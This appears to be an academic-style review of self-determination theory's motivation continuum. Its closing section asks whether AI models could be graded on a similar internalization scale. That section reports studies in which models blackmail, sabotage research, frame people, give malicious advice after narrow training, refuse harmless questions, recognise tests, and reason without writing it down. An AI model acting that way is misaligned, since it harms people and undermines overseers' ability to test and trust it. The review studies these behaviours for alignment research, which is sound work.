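Separate scores for autonomous and controlling reasons suggest that students' autonomous reasons are related to good feelings but hardly to bad ones, and their controlling reasons to bad feelings but hardly to good ones. The index alone would show only that more self-determined students have more good feelings and fewer bad ones. Both scores together explain about 20% of the variation in positive feelings, compared with 10% for the index, and about 20% of the variation in negative feelings, compared with about 15%.

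Marcinko and colleagues expected autonomous reasons to reduce physical complaints through positive feelings, but they found no such effect. The only indirect link in their component-level analyses ran from controlling reasons through negative feelings to complaints. This suggests relieving students of pressure, whereas a result for the index could just as easily suggest making their goals more enjoyable. The evidence for relieving pressure is thin, however. All the measures are self-reports taken at one time, and correlations of .00 and .12 are too close together, even with 486 students, to rule out that the two kinds of reasons have equal and opposite effects on complaints. The results for feelings are much stronger.

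Intrinsic motivation and incentives may also predict different aspects of performance. In a meta-analysis by Cerasoli and colleagues that Ryan and colleagues review, intrinsic motivation predicted the quality of people's work far better than incentives did, with coefficients of .35 and .06. Incentives were the better predictor of quantity (.33, against .24 for intrinsic motivation). This isn't a direct test of the index, because incentives are conditions people work under, while the index scores the reasons they report. But a formula that always subtracts external reasons is unlikely to suit both outcomes.

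### When one score is enough

Supporters of the index can object that much of this evidence doesn't show that it measures autonomy badly. The index could measure autonomy correctly even if guilt and enjoyment have further effects, just as a thermometer measures temperature well even though humidity also affects how comfortable people feel. According to SDT, each type of motivation has consequences beyond those of its degree of autonomy, so the theory gives no reason to expect one score to predict everything.

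That is a fair defence if the index measures autonomy better than its parts do, but the evidence that it does is modest. In Sheldon and colleagues' samples, the unweighted index correlated .35 on average with acting on one's own values, barely more than identified regulation did alone. It correlated −.30 with susceptibility to control, slightly more weakly than shame or external regulation did. The index does have the advantage of being related to both measures, which none of those three types is to the same extent.

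One score is therefore reasonable when the question is about the overall balance of someone's reasons and the outcome is broad, such as general satisfaction. It is also practical in small samples, where the more elaborate models often fail to produce estimates, and in studies that question people many times and can include only a few items. Howard and colleagues accept simplified scores for hypotheses only about the degree of self-determination, but prefer the separate types wherever researchers can use them.

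The case for a single score is much weaker in exercise and volunteering, where introjection can help, and in studies of grades or persistence, where conviction may matter more than enjoyment. It is weakest when someone has to decide what to change. A school could raise its pupils' average index by making lessons more interesting, by explaining why they matter, or by threatening pupils less. The index would show the same gain for each policy, though their costs differ. Reporting the subscales beside the index takes a few lines in a table and lets readers see which of these changes took place.

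## Whether the order holds within one person

Most of the evidence for the continuum compares different people. For example, students who report more guilt than their classmates also tend to report more conviction. This doesn't show that the chemistry student feels more conviction on days when she feels more guilt, yet anyone who wants to change her reasons needs to know how they change together within her.

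### A correlation that changes sign

Suppose three students rate their external and identified reasons for studying on three days, from 1 to 7.

| Student | Monday: external, identified | Tuesday: external, identified | Wednesday: external, identified | Average: external, identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 3 | 2, 2 | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Ben | 3, 5 | 4, 4 | 5, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Cara | 5, 7 | 6, 6 | 7, 5 | 6, 6 |

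External and identified reasons correlate at 1.00 across the students' averages, but at −1.00 across each student's own days. Both can be true because students from ambitious families may have more reasons of every kind, while an argument with a parent can stop a student from thinking about nursing that day.

A survey of many such students, each questioned on one random day, would produce a correlation of .60. That figure mixes the two levels, and the survey would not reveal the negative link. The two levels can also match, but researchers can only tell whether they do by questioning the same people repeatedly.

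### From week to week

Sosin, Kramer and Neubauer (2024), in *Week-to-Week Fluctuations in Autonomous Study Motivation*, followed 488 university students in Germany for up to 30 weeks. At the end of each week, the students rated 12 reasons for that week's studying, three for each of four types of motivation from external to intrinsic. They returned about 6,000 questionnaires, 55% of the possible number. The researchers split each answer into the student's usual level and that week's departure from it, and estimated correlations for each part.

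| Pair | Between students | Within a student |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic, identified | .97 | .94 |
| External, introjected | .59 | .23 |
| Intrinsic, introjected | No clear link | Positive |
| Intrinsic, external | Negative | No clear link |

Sosin and colleagues predicted that the first two correlations would be positive at both levels, and they took the result as support for a simplex-like pattern. This is a weak test because two unrelated clusters of reasons would also produce these positive correlations. The last two rows are more informative. At both levels, intrinsic motivation is related most strongly to identified regulation, less to introjected and least to external, which matches their order on the continuum.

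The two ends of the continuum were less consistently opposed within students than between them. Students who generally enjoyed their studies more than others reported less outside pressure, but students did not reliably report less pressure in weeks when they enjoyed their studies more than usual. The Relative Autonomy Index therefore fits differences between these students better than changes within them.

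A four-factor model fitted better than models with one or two factors, but the students hardly distinguished interest from importance, which correlated at .94 and .97. The model's average error in reproducing the correlations was .04 within students and .13 between students, the latter above the limit of .08 that Sosin and colleagues had set.

Still, the reasons do change. About a third of the variation in the index came from the same student scoring differently from week to week, although some of that is measurement error. In weeks when a student's index was above her own average, she also reported more positive and fewer negative feelings.

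Earlier diary studies mostly combined the types into autonomous and controlled motivation, so they can't test the full order. They do show that patterns between people can differ from patterns within one person. Sosin and colleagues describe a 2011 study by Perunovic and colleagues, who asked people about goals they had worked on in the previous two hours. People with more controlled motivation than others had more negative feelings but not fewer positive ones. At moments when a person's own controlled motivation was higher, that person had more negative feelings and fewer positive ones.

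### From course to course

A person's reasons also vary between activities. In *A multilevel perspective on self-determination theory*, Clegg, Levine and colleagues (2022) measured each of 346 students' autonomous and controlled motivation in eight areas of life, including academic performance and intimate relationships. The study's "within-person" differences are between areas of life, not between days.

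In 2025, psychologists at the University of Geneva published a closer study of such differences. First-year psychology students rated their reasons for attending five courses and for studying psychology in general. For each type of regulation separately, the researchers compared nine models of the answers. The models combined three ways of relating the courses to psychology in general with three ways of accounting for the same items being repeated for every course. The researchers refitted all nine to 5,000 resampled versions of the data.

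The model that usually won had a general level of motivation, course-specific parts that could correlate, and factors for the repeated items. For 314 students who answered a questionnaire with seven types, it divided the explained variation like this:

| Type | General | Course | Item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic, stimulation | 19% | 70% | 11% |
| Intrinsic, achievement | 19% | 51% | 30% |
| Identified | 22% | 53% | 25% |
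| Introjected, approach | 19% | 24% | 57% |
| Introjected, avoidance | 11% | 15% | 74% |
| External, approach | 7% | 19% | 74% |
| External, avoidance | 6% | 29% | 65% |

A student's enjoyment and conviction depended heavily on the course, while her answers about guilt, pride and pressure depended much more on the particular item. For example, a student who says she works to avoid disappointing a teacher will tend to say so about every course.

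The Geneva researchers concluded that course-specificity increases along the continuum. The figures look to me more like a gap between two groups, with autonomous types at 51% or more and controlled types at 29% or less. Within the controlled group, external avoidance is more course-specific than either form of introjection, which contradicts the continuum's order.

The choice of model is also less secure than 5,000 resamples suggest, because the researchers compared the models only in resamples where all nine produced estimates. That happened in 23 resamples for stimulation and in none for the two external types.

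None of the nine models includes two types of regulation at once, so the study doesn't test their order. It does suggest why pressure and enjoyment might be only weakly opposed within a person. If the chemistry student feels much the same pressure in every course, her pressure can't fall much in the courses she enjoys. Her balance of reasons would still differ between chemistry and history, but mainly because her interest and conviction differ.

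### Profiles of reasons

Latent profile analysis looks at how several types combine in the same person. It assumes that the population contains a few hidden groups, each with its own average and spread on every type of motivation. In the form used below, the probability density of a person's set of scores x is

f(x) = Σₖ πₖ Πⱼ N(xⱼ; μⱼₖ, σ²ⱼₖ)

Here πₖ is the share of people in group k, and N is a normal curve with that group's mean and variance for type j. Multiplying the curves assumes that the types are unrelated within a group, so differences between the groups have to explain all the correlations between types. The analysis then gives each person a probability of belonging to each group.

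In *Motivation Profiles at Work*, Howard, Gagné and colleagues (2016) applied this to 723 Canadian and 286 Belgian employees and found four similar profiles in both countries. The scores below are for the Canadians, in standard deviations from the Canadian average. I averaged the two external subscales.

| Profile | Share, Canada | Share, Belgium | Amotivation | External | Introjected | Identified | Intrinsic |
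|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amotivated | 27.6% | 13.1% | 1.03 | 0.15 | −0.33 | −0.84 | −0.87 |
| Moderately autonomous | 11.5% | 27.8% | −0.55 | −1.19 | −0.47 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Highly motivated | 25.6% | 22.0% | −0.52 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Balanced | 35.3% | 37.1% | −0.25 | 0.06 | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.11 |

If each employee had a position on the continuum, different profiles should peak at different types of motivation, with scores falling on both sides of the peak. The amotivated and highly motivated profiles slope in the expected direction. But no profile in either country peaks clearly at introjected or identified regulation, so the profiles don't look like successive positions on the continuum.

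If employees differed only in amount of motivation, their profiles would be parallel. The highly motivated and moderately autonomous profiles, which Howard and colleagues describe as similar in shape but different in level, are only roughly parallel. The highly motivated group scores about 1.5 standard deviations higher on external regulation but only about 0.7 higher on intrinsic motivation.

Howard and colleagues also measured performance, engagement, satisfaction and burnout in Belgium, and those two groups did about equally well on all four. Yet the highly motivated group would score much lower on the Relative Autonomy Index, because the index subtracts that group's higher scores for guilt and pressure.

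Differences in the shape of people's profiles would be the hardest to fit on a line. An employee with high intrinsic and external scores but a low introjected score has no single position on it. *A profile approach to self-determination theory motivations at work* (2012) reported a similar pattern. According to Howard and colleagues' summary, one of its five groups had moderate scores on most types but a low score on introjection. Such people count against the order of the types only if they are common enough to change the correlations.

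In their 2020 review, Howard and colleagues list eight studies whose profiles mostly have one peak and six whose profiles don't fully fit that pattern. Many of the exceptions were very small groups, and the reviewers think these may reflect chance or a few unusual people. They give particular weight to Wang and colleagues' 2016 study of 3,220 students in physical education. In that study, profiles based on four separate types of motivation followed the continuum more closely than profiles based on autonomous and controlled motivation, because combining the types had hidden differences between them.

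I give the single peaks less weight than the review does. Profiles have to reproduce the correlations between types, so if neighbouring types correlate positively, a group that is high on one will usually be high on the next. Most profiles will then look orderly for the same reason the correlation table does.

Standardized scores also make it hard to compare the strength of one person's reasons. The "balanced" employees are near the average on every reason, but their reasons aren't necessarily equally strong. If most employees rate importance above pressure, so do they. Similarly, a group with a peak on one reason scores higher on it than other employees do, but it may not be the members' main reason for working.

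The number of profiles is partly a judgement too. In both countries the fit kept improving up to eight profiles, the most that Howard and colleagues tried. They chose four because the gains had levelled off and a fifth profile only split an existing one. People who vary smoothly, with no natural groups, could produce the same result.

Later researchers have tried to separate a person's overall self-determination from their mix of reasons. Gillet, Morin and Ndiaye (2020) criticize earlier profile studies for not always doing so. Howard, Morin and Gagné (2021), in *A longitudinal analysis of motivation profiles at work*, examine the continuum by combining profiles with analyses of the separate variables. This is sensible because a profile alone doesn't distinguish the effect of a person's general level of self-determination from the effect of one type of motivation.

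### Movement along the line

Few studies follow individuals closely enough to show whether they move from external reasons through guilt to conviction. In 2020, Howard and colleagues described research on the structure of motivation as almost entirely cross-sectional, meaning it measured each person only once. They also noted that nobody had settled whether people hold several reasons at once or cycle through them.

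Weekly questionnaires don't settle the question either, because a student who reports both guilt and interest for one week may have felt them together, or felt guilty on Monday and interested on Thursday.

Sosin and colleagues found that the average index fell during the summer semester, rose at the start of the winter semester and then fell again, which is not a trend towards conviction. Some of the rise may be due to new first-semester students, who joined the study that winter. The index can't show whether it fell because students lost interest or because they came under more pressure.

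Group averages can suggest a sequence that nobody followed. Suppose 20 students all revise for external reasons in September. By December, ten are revising out of guilt. By March, those ten have gone back to external reasons, while the other ten have moved straight from external reasons to conviction. The class averages show introjected regulation rising, then falling as identified regulation rises, although no student went from guilt to conviction.

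Researchers can also make the opposite mistake. If they question a student only once a term, they can miss two weeks in which she studied out of guilt, after studying out of obedience and before studying out of conviction. She will then seem to have skipped a type of motivation.

Even perfect records of such changes would provide little evidence about the continuum. Self-determination theory (SDT) doesn't require people to pass through the types in turn, so a student who goes directly from external to identified regulation doesn't contradict it. A fixed sequence wouldn't prove the order either. Children may learn to obey a rule before they can feel guilty about breaking it, but that wouldn't make guilt more autonomous than obedience.

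Evidence about why people's reasons change, and how the change feels to them, could count more strongly against SDT. If giving people a good rationale and supporting their autonomy repeatedly moved them from conviction to guilt, SDT's account of internalization would be hard to defend. The order itself would be in doubt if students who moved from guilt to conviction did not feel that their studying had become more their own. Sosin and colleagues collected weekly ratings of both reasons and autonomy that could test this, but their main analyses related students' needs to the combined index, not to each type of reason.

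## Whether AI models could be graded on one internalization scale

Developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first on a huge amount of text and then on examples and rewards that favour good answers. A model that behaves well in tests may behave well everywhere, or only in situations that resemble its training. One could try to grade models on a scale from "complies when rewarded or watched" to "acts from values it holds across situations", and SDT's continuum looks like such a scale.

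No published study seems to have tested whether SDT's regulations fall in order in language models. The closest studies address parts of the question, such as how models answer questionnaires and whether their good and bad conduct vary together.

### What the scale would have to measure

A model gets all its dispositions from training, so their origin can't show how internalized each one is. We could instead look at what the model's conduct currently depends on. If a model tells the truth only when it is told in the prompt that someone will check, its honesty resembles external regulation.

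But a person may also stay honest when no one is checking because she would feel guilty otherwise, which is introjected rather than identified regulation. Comparing watched with unwatched behavior can therefore distinguish external regulation from the rest of the continuum, but not introjected from identified regulation.

Cases where following a rule doesn't serve its purpose might help in grading internalization. Suppose developers train a model to refuse questions about poisons, so that it won't help poisoners. A model that follows the purpose should still tell a parent which garden plants are dangerous to toddlers. But a refusal could also come from misunderstanding the question, so these cases partly measure comprehension.

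The human evidence also rests on many respondents, on several items for each type of reason, and on answers that reflect people's reasons at least roughly. It is hard to find as many AI models as human respondents. The 2017 meta-analysis covered more than 205,000 people, while the studies of models below cover between 3 and 134 models. With 24 independent models, a correlation of .30 has a 95% confidence interval from about −.12 to .63, so it can't be distinguished from a correlation of .10. Models from the same developer aren't independent, because they share data and methods. Researchers could add checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), but those show how one model changes, and an order found across individuals may not hold within one individual.

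### Asking the models

Putting the same question to one model many times doesn't create many respondents. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the same answer every time to most items. To get variation, they had each model answer as 100 invented people. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) describes a similar method with 1,250 combinations of biographies and instructions. The resulting variation is between characters, so if guilt and conviction correlated across them, the model might only have learned from human writing how the two usually go together.

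People's answers to the questionnaire that Sühr and colleagues used fall into five groups, one for each "Big Five" personality trait, but the answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 did not, even when the models answered as invented people. On a second questionnaire, the models tended to agree with opposite statements, such as being introverted and being extraverted. This bias toward agreeing was 1.5 points on a five-point scale for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 and 0.6 for GPT-4, compared with about zero for people.

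The reliability scores did not reveal these problems. In one setting, Llama 2's answers had an average reliability of .94 within each trait, but a statistical model with one factor per trait fitted them very badly (a comparative fit index of .49). Newer AI models may answer differently from these 2023 ones, but the result shows that consistent answers don't establish that a questionnaire measures the same thing in AI models as in people.

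In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' self-reports predict their behaviour. They gave 12 models questionnaires on the Big Five and self-control, then tasks adapted from psychology, such as a card game that measures risk-taking. (The self-control questionnaire is also called the Self-Regulation Questionnaire, but it is unrelated to Ryan and Connell's.) Only about 24% of the links between self-reports and behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction expected from research on people, compared with 50% by chance.

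Telling a model to be agreeable greatly raised its agreeableness score but hardly changed how often it gave in to a user's opinion. Larger models did somewhat better, but only Qwen3 235B was clearly above chance, matching the expected direction 82% of the time. Self-reports may become more informative as models improve, but researchers would have to show this before basing a scale on them.

The study closest to SDT had more favourable results. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do each of about 1,300 tasks. Two ratings of the same task correlated .88 on average, and the ratings predicted which of two tasks a model would choose. This doesn't contradict Han and colleagues' result, since a rating of a specific task can predict a choice even if a general self-description predicts little.

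Nahum and colleagues also put short messages before the tasks. Some promised $1,000 or threatened punishment, others appealed to guilt or to a larger purpose, and others called the task pointless. In SDT's terms, these roughly cover external, introjected and identified regulation and amotivation. The encouraging messages raised the models' ratings of their own motivation but had mixed effects on their work, while the discouraging ones lowered both. Because the models rated only how motivated they were, not why, the results can't show whether the types of motivation have an order.

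In another part of the study, the models rated five aspects of each task. Interest, challenge and value formed one factor, and mastery and fear formed another. The link between interest and value resembles the strong correlation between intrinsic and identified motivation in people. However, these correlations are across tasks rather than models, and none of the five ratings concerns guilt or reward.

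It is also unclear what the ratings describe. They correlated .47 with human participants' guesses about how motivated a typical person would be, and the models reported high motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter, which none of them can physically do. These results suggest that the ratings partly reproduce what people write about human motives. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) similarly cautions that human motivation surveys presume agency and needs that models may lack.

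### Whether good conduct varies together

Researchers can correlate models' behaviour instead of relying on self-reports. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, such as protecting privacy and accepting correction. Another model scored each response from 1 (failure) to 5 (exemplary). Models that did well on one behaviour usually did well on the others, with an average correlation of .54. The first principal component explained 60% of the variation and the second explained 8%. Petrova and Burden compare this to the general factor in human intelligence.

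That is considerable evidence for a common dimension of conduct, but not for one of internalization, because all 37 scores measure how well a model behaved rather than why it behaved that way. Similarly, children who do their maths homework probably tend to do their history homework too, but this correlation doesn't show whether they work from fear or from interest.

The common dimension may not be purely one of conduct either. Among the 19 models with a score on a general capability index, that score correlated .72 with the common dimension, so the two share about half their variance. Using a single judge may also add to the correlations, if its general impression of a model affects every score. The judge's scores agreed well with human ratings (.84), but the judge and the human raters rarely identified the same failings. Petrova and Burden also note that developers may train for many kinds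 of good conduct at once.

Self-preservation looks unrelated to the general factor. It was the only behaviour with a negative loading, which Petrova and Burden take as a possible sign of tension with the rest of alignment, but the loading was −.11, which is indistinguishable from zero with 24 models.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports a different structure among 134 models on eight safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). One factor explained 47% of the variation and fitted poorly, while three factors explained 77% and fitted well. The first of the three had benchmarks of harmful requests at one end and a benchmark of harmless questions that look harmful at the other. Models that were stricter with harmful requests tended to refuse more harmless ones too. A second factor, which included a test of truthfulness, was almost unrelated to this strictness (a correlation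 of .01).

The two studies' results may differ partly because the studies include different measures. Adding a test that penalizes needless refusals can split what would otherwise look like one factor of good conduct, much as adding amotivation changed the main component of human motivation.

One dimension may be enough to describe refusals. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) analyses harmful requests in several languages and finds one dominant factor, with an eigenvalue more than seven times the next largest. It also cites a 2024 study by Arditi and colleagues, who traced refusal to a single direction inside the network, meaning a pattern of internal activity that researchers can strengthen or suppress. But Han and colleagues describe other work that found directions for particular traits, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Finding a direction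 for refusal doesn't show that honesty or acceptance of correction depends on the same direction.

### What training on one task changes

Correlations between models can come from developers' habits, so experiments that change one model are better evidence of a shared disposition. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, published in *Nature* in January 2026, Betley and colleagues trained models to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The models also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, for example by giving malicious advice. They did not show this broader misbehavior when the training examples said that the user wanted flawed code for a class on computer security.

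The second result is especially relevant to SDT because the code was equally flawed in both cases, so the difference seems to depend on the intention the examples implied. This suggests that narrow training can change a model's behavior more broadly, and that the reasons behind the examples affect what carries over. It doesn't show that the broader change is movement along a scale from compliance to conviction. A model that gives malicious advice has become worse, but it doesn't necessarily depend more on rewards.

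Training towards good conduct has often had narrower effects. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models could be tempted to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted similar temptations lowered this only to 15%. Adding reasoning about ethics to the examples lowered it to about 3%, and using more such examples lowered it to about 1%. But training on cases like the tests did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits.

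Kutasov and colleagues then trained on conversations in which the user, not the AI, faced the dilemma and the AI gave careful advice. This worked as well on the original tests with about one twenty-eighth as much data, and the resulting model did best of those compared on the audits' overall measure of misconduct. In factor-model terms, training on advice seems to have changed something that several indicators share, rather than the single indicator changed by training on test-like cases.

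These results are stronger evidence against grading a model by its score on one test than against a common dimension. They also resemble Deci and colleagues' finding that a meaningful rationale helps people internalize a dull task. The comparison is loose because a model may learn to produce ethical reasoning that doesn't guide its conduct.

Kutasov and colleagues looked for this problem when they trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Models that recalled the constitution better also resisted blackmail more, which suggests that they had done more than memorize it. Yet the models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, and this gap persisted in the later Claude Opus 4.5. A person who could state her school's values but gave different ones as her own would not have fully internalized them.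 The gap in a model might also mean incomplete internalization, or it might reflect how the model interprets the word "you".

More recent evidence is mixed. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents designed training to correct ten failings, including deception and sycophancy, one at a time. The best methods also worked on a benchmark not used in training and in longer audits, so a correction can extend beyond the test that prompted it. But the ten failings could still reflect ten separate dispositions, because a single scale would also require that correcting deception reduce sycophancy.

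Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If all good conduct depended on one disposition, narrow training should improve it broadly about as easily as Betley and colleagues' training damaged it. The experiments used different models and data, so the asymmetry isn't decisive, but it makes a single scale less plausible.

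### What a test of the order could look like

As an illustration, suppose researchers measured four features of honesty in many models, with several tests for each:

- **Checking:** how much more honest a model is when the prompt says that someone will check its answers (external).
- **Blame:** how much more honest it is when the prompt says that lying would be shameful (introjected).
- **Purpose:** how well it applies the reasons for honesty to cases that the usual rules don't cover (identified).
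- **Breadth:** how honest it remains in unfamiliar work where a lie would help it finish (integrated).

The table gives three sets of invented correlations across models.

| Pair | One ordered scale | Two unrelated pairs | General factor, no order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking, blame | .50 | .10 | .54 |
| Blame, purpose | .30 | .05 | .54 |
| Purpose, breadth | .60 | .05 | .54 |
| Checking, purpose | −.10 | .40 | .54 |
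| Blame, breadth | .10 | .35 | .54 |
| Checking, breadth | −.40 | .00 | .54 |

The first set would support one scale. All six comparisons between a nearer and a farther type go in the predicted direction, which is all that SDT clearly requires. In the second set, only two of the six do, so models with the same overall score could behave very differently when nobody checks.

The third set gives every pair of types the same correlation, the average from Petrova and Burden. One factor would explain nearly two-thirds of the variation, but the types would have no order because each would be equally close to all the others. A strong general factor can therefore exist without a continuum.

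Even the first set would need careful interpretation, because checking and breadth would correlate negatively almost by definition. A model that is honest everywhere has no room to become more honest when someone checks. The correlations of blame with purpose and breadth would be more informative, because they bear on the difference between guilt and conviction, which is harder to detect. Researchers would also need to repeat the analysis for conduct other than honesty. A model could depend on checks for honesty but not for privacy, just as a student can have different reasons for studying chemistry and history.

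### Whether the scale would work for more capable models

A scale that orders today's models need not order tomorrow's. Comparing groups requires measurement invariance, which means that a test relates to the underlying trait in the same way in each group. Sühr and colleagues write this as

F(x | w, v) = F(x | w)

Here x is a set of answers, w is the level of the trait, v is the group, and F is the distribution of answers. Two models with the same level of the trait should have the same distribution of answers, even if they belong to different generations.

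Researchers can test this in steps. For a single test, let

x = τ + λw + ε

where τ is the average score when the trait is at zero, λ is how strongly the score rises with the trait, and ε is error. They first check whether λ is the same in both groups, then whether τ is. Comparing the groups' average scores requires both.

Suppose λ is 10 in two generations of models, but τ is 60 in the older one and 90 in the newer one because developers trained the newer models on similar cases. An older model with a trait level of 2 scores 80 and a newer model with a level of 0 scores 90, so the newer model ranks higher even though its trait level is lower.

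Something like this may already have happened. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on cases like the blackmail test, almost never blackmailed anyone in that test. Claude Opus 4.5 did equally well without such training. But in situations far from that training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, so similar blackmail scores did not indicate similar behavior elsewhere.

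Greater capability could also change how the types relate. Among weak models, those that depend more on checks may understand the purpose of honesty less. Stronger models might both depend on checks and understand that purpose, because working out what a grader will reward often requires understanding why the rule exists. The two would then correlate positively, as in the second set of invented correlations, and the order would fail even though it had held for earlier models.

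Models can often recognise a test, which makes it harder to create the unwatched conditions needed to identify the lower end of the scale. Their written reasoning may not make up for this, because it may omit the considerations the scale is meant to grade. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down.

Some tests may become too easy. The models in Petrova and Burden's study already averaged 4.65 out of 5 on refusing harmful content, which leaves little room to separate the best ones. Harder tests would separate them again, but researchers would need to give the old and new tests to the same models to link the new scores to the old scale. They could also fit the scale to one generation of models and check whether its order and loadings hold in the next. They would have to repeat this check with each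 new generation before comparing its scores with older ones.
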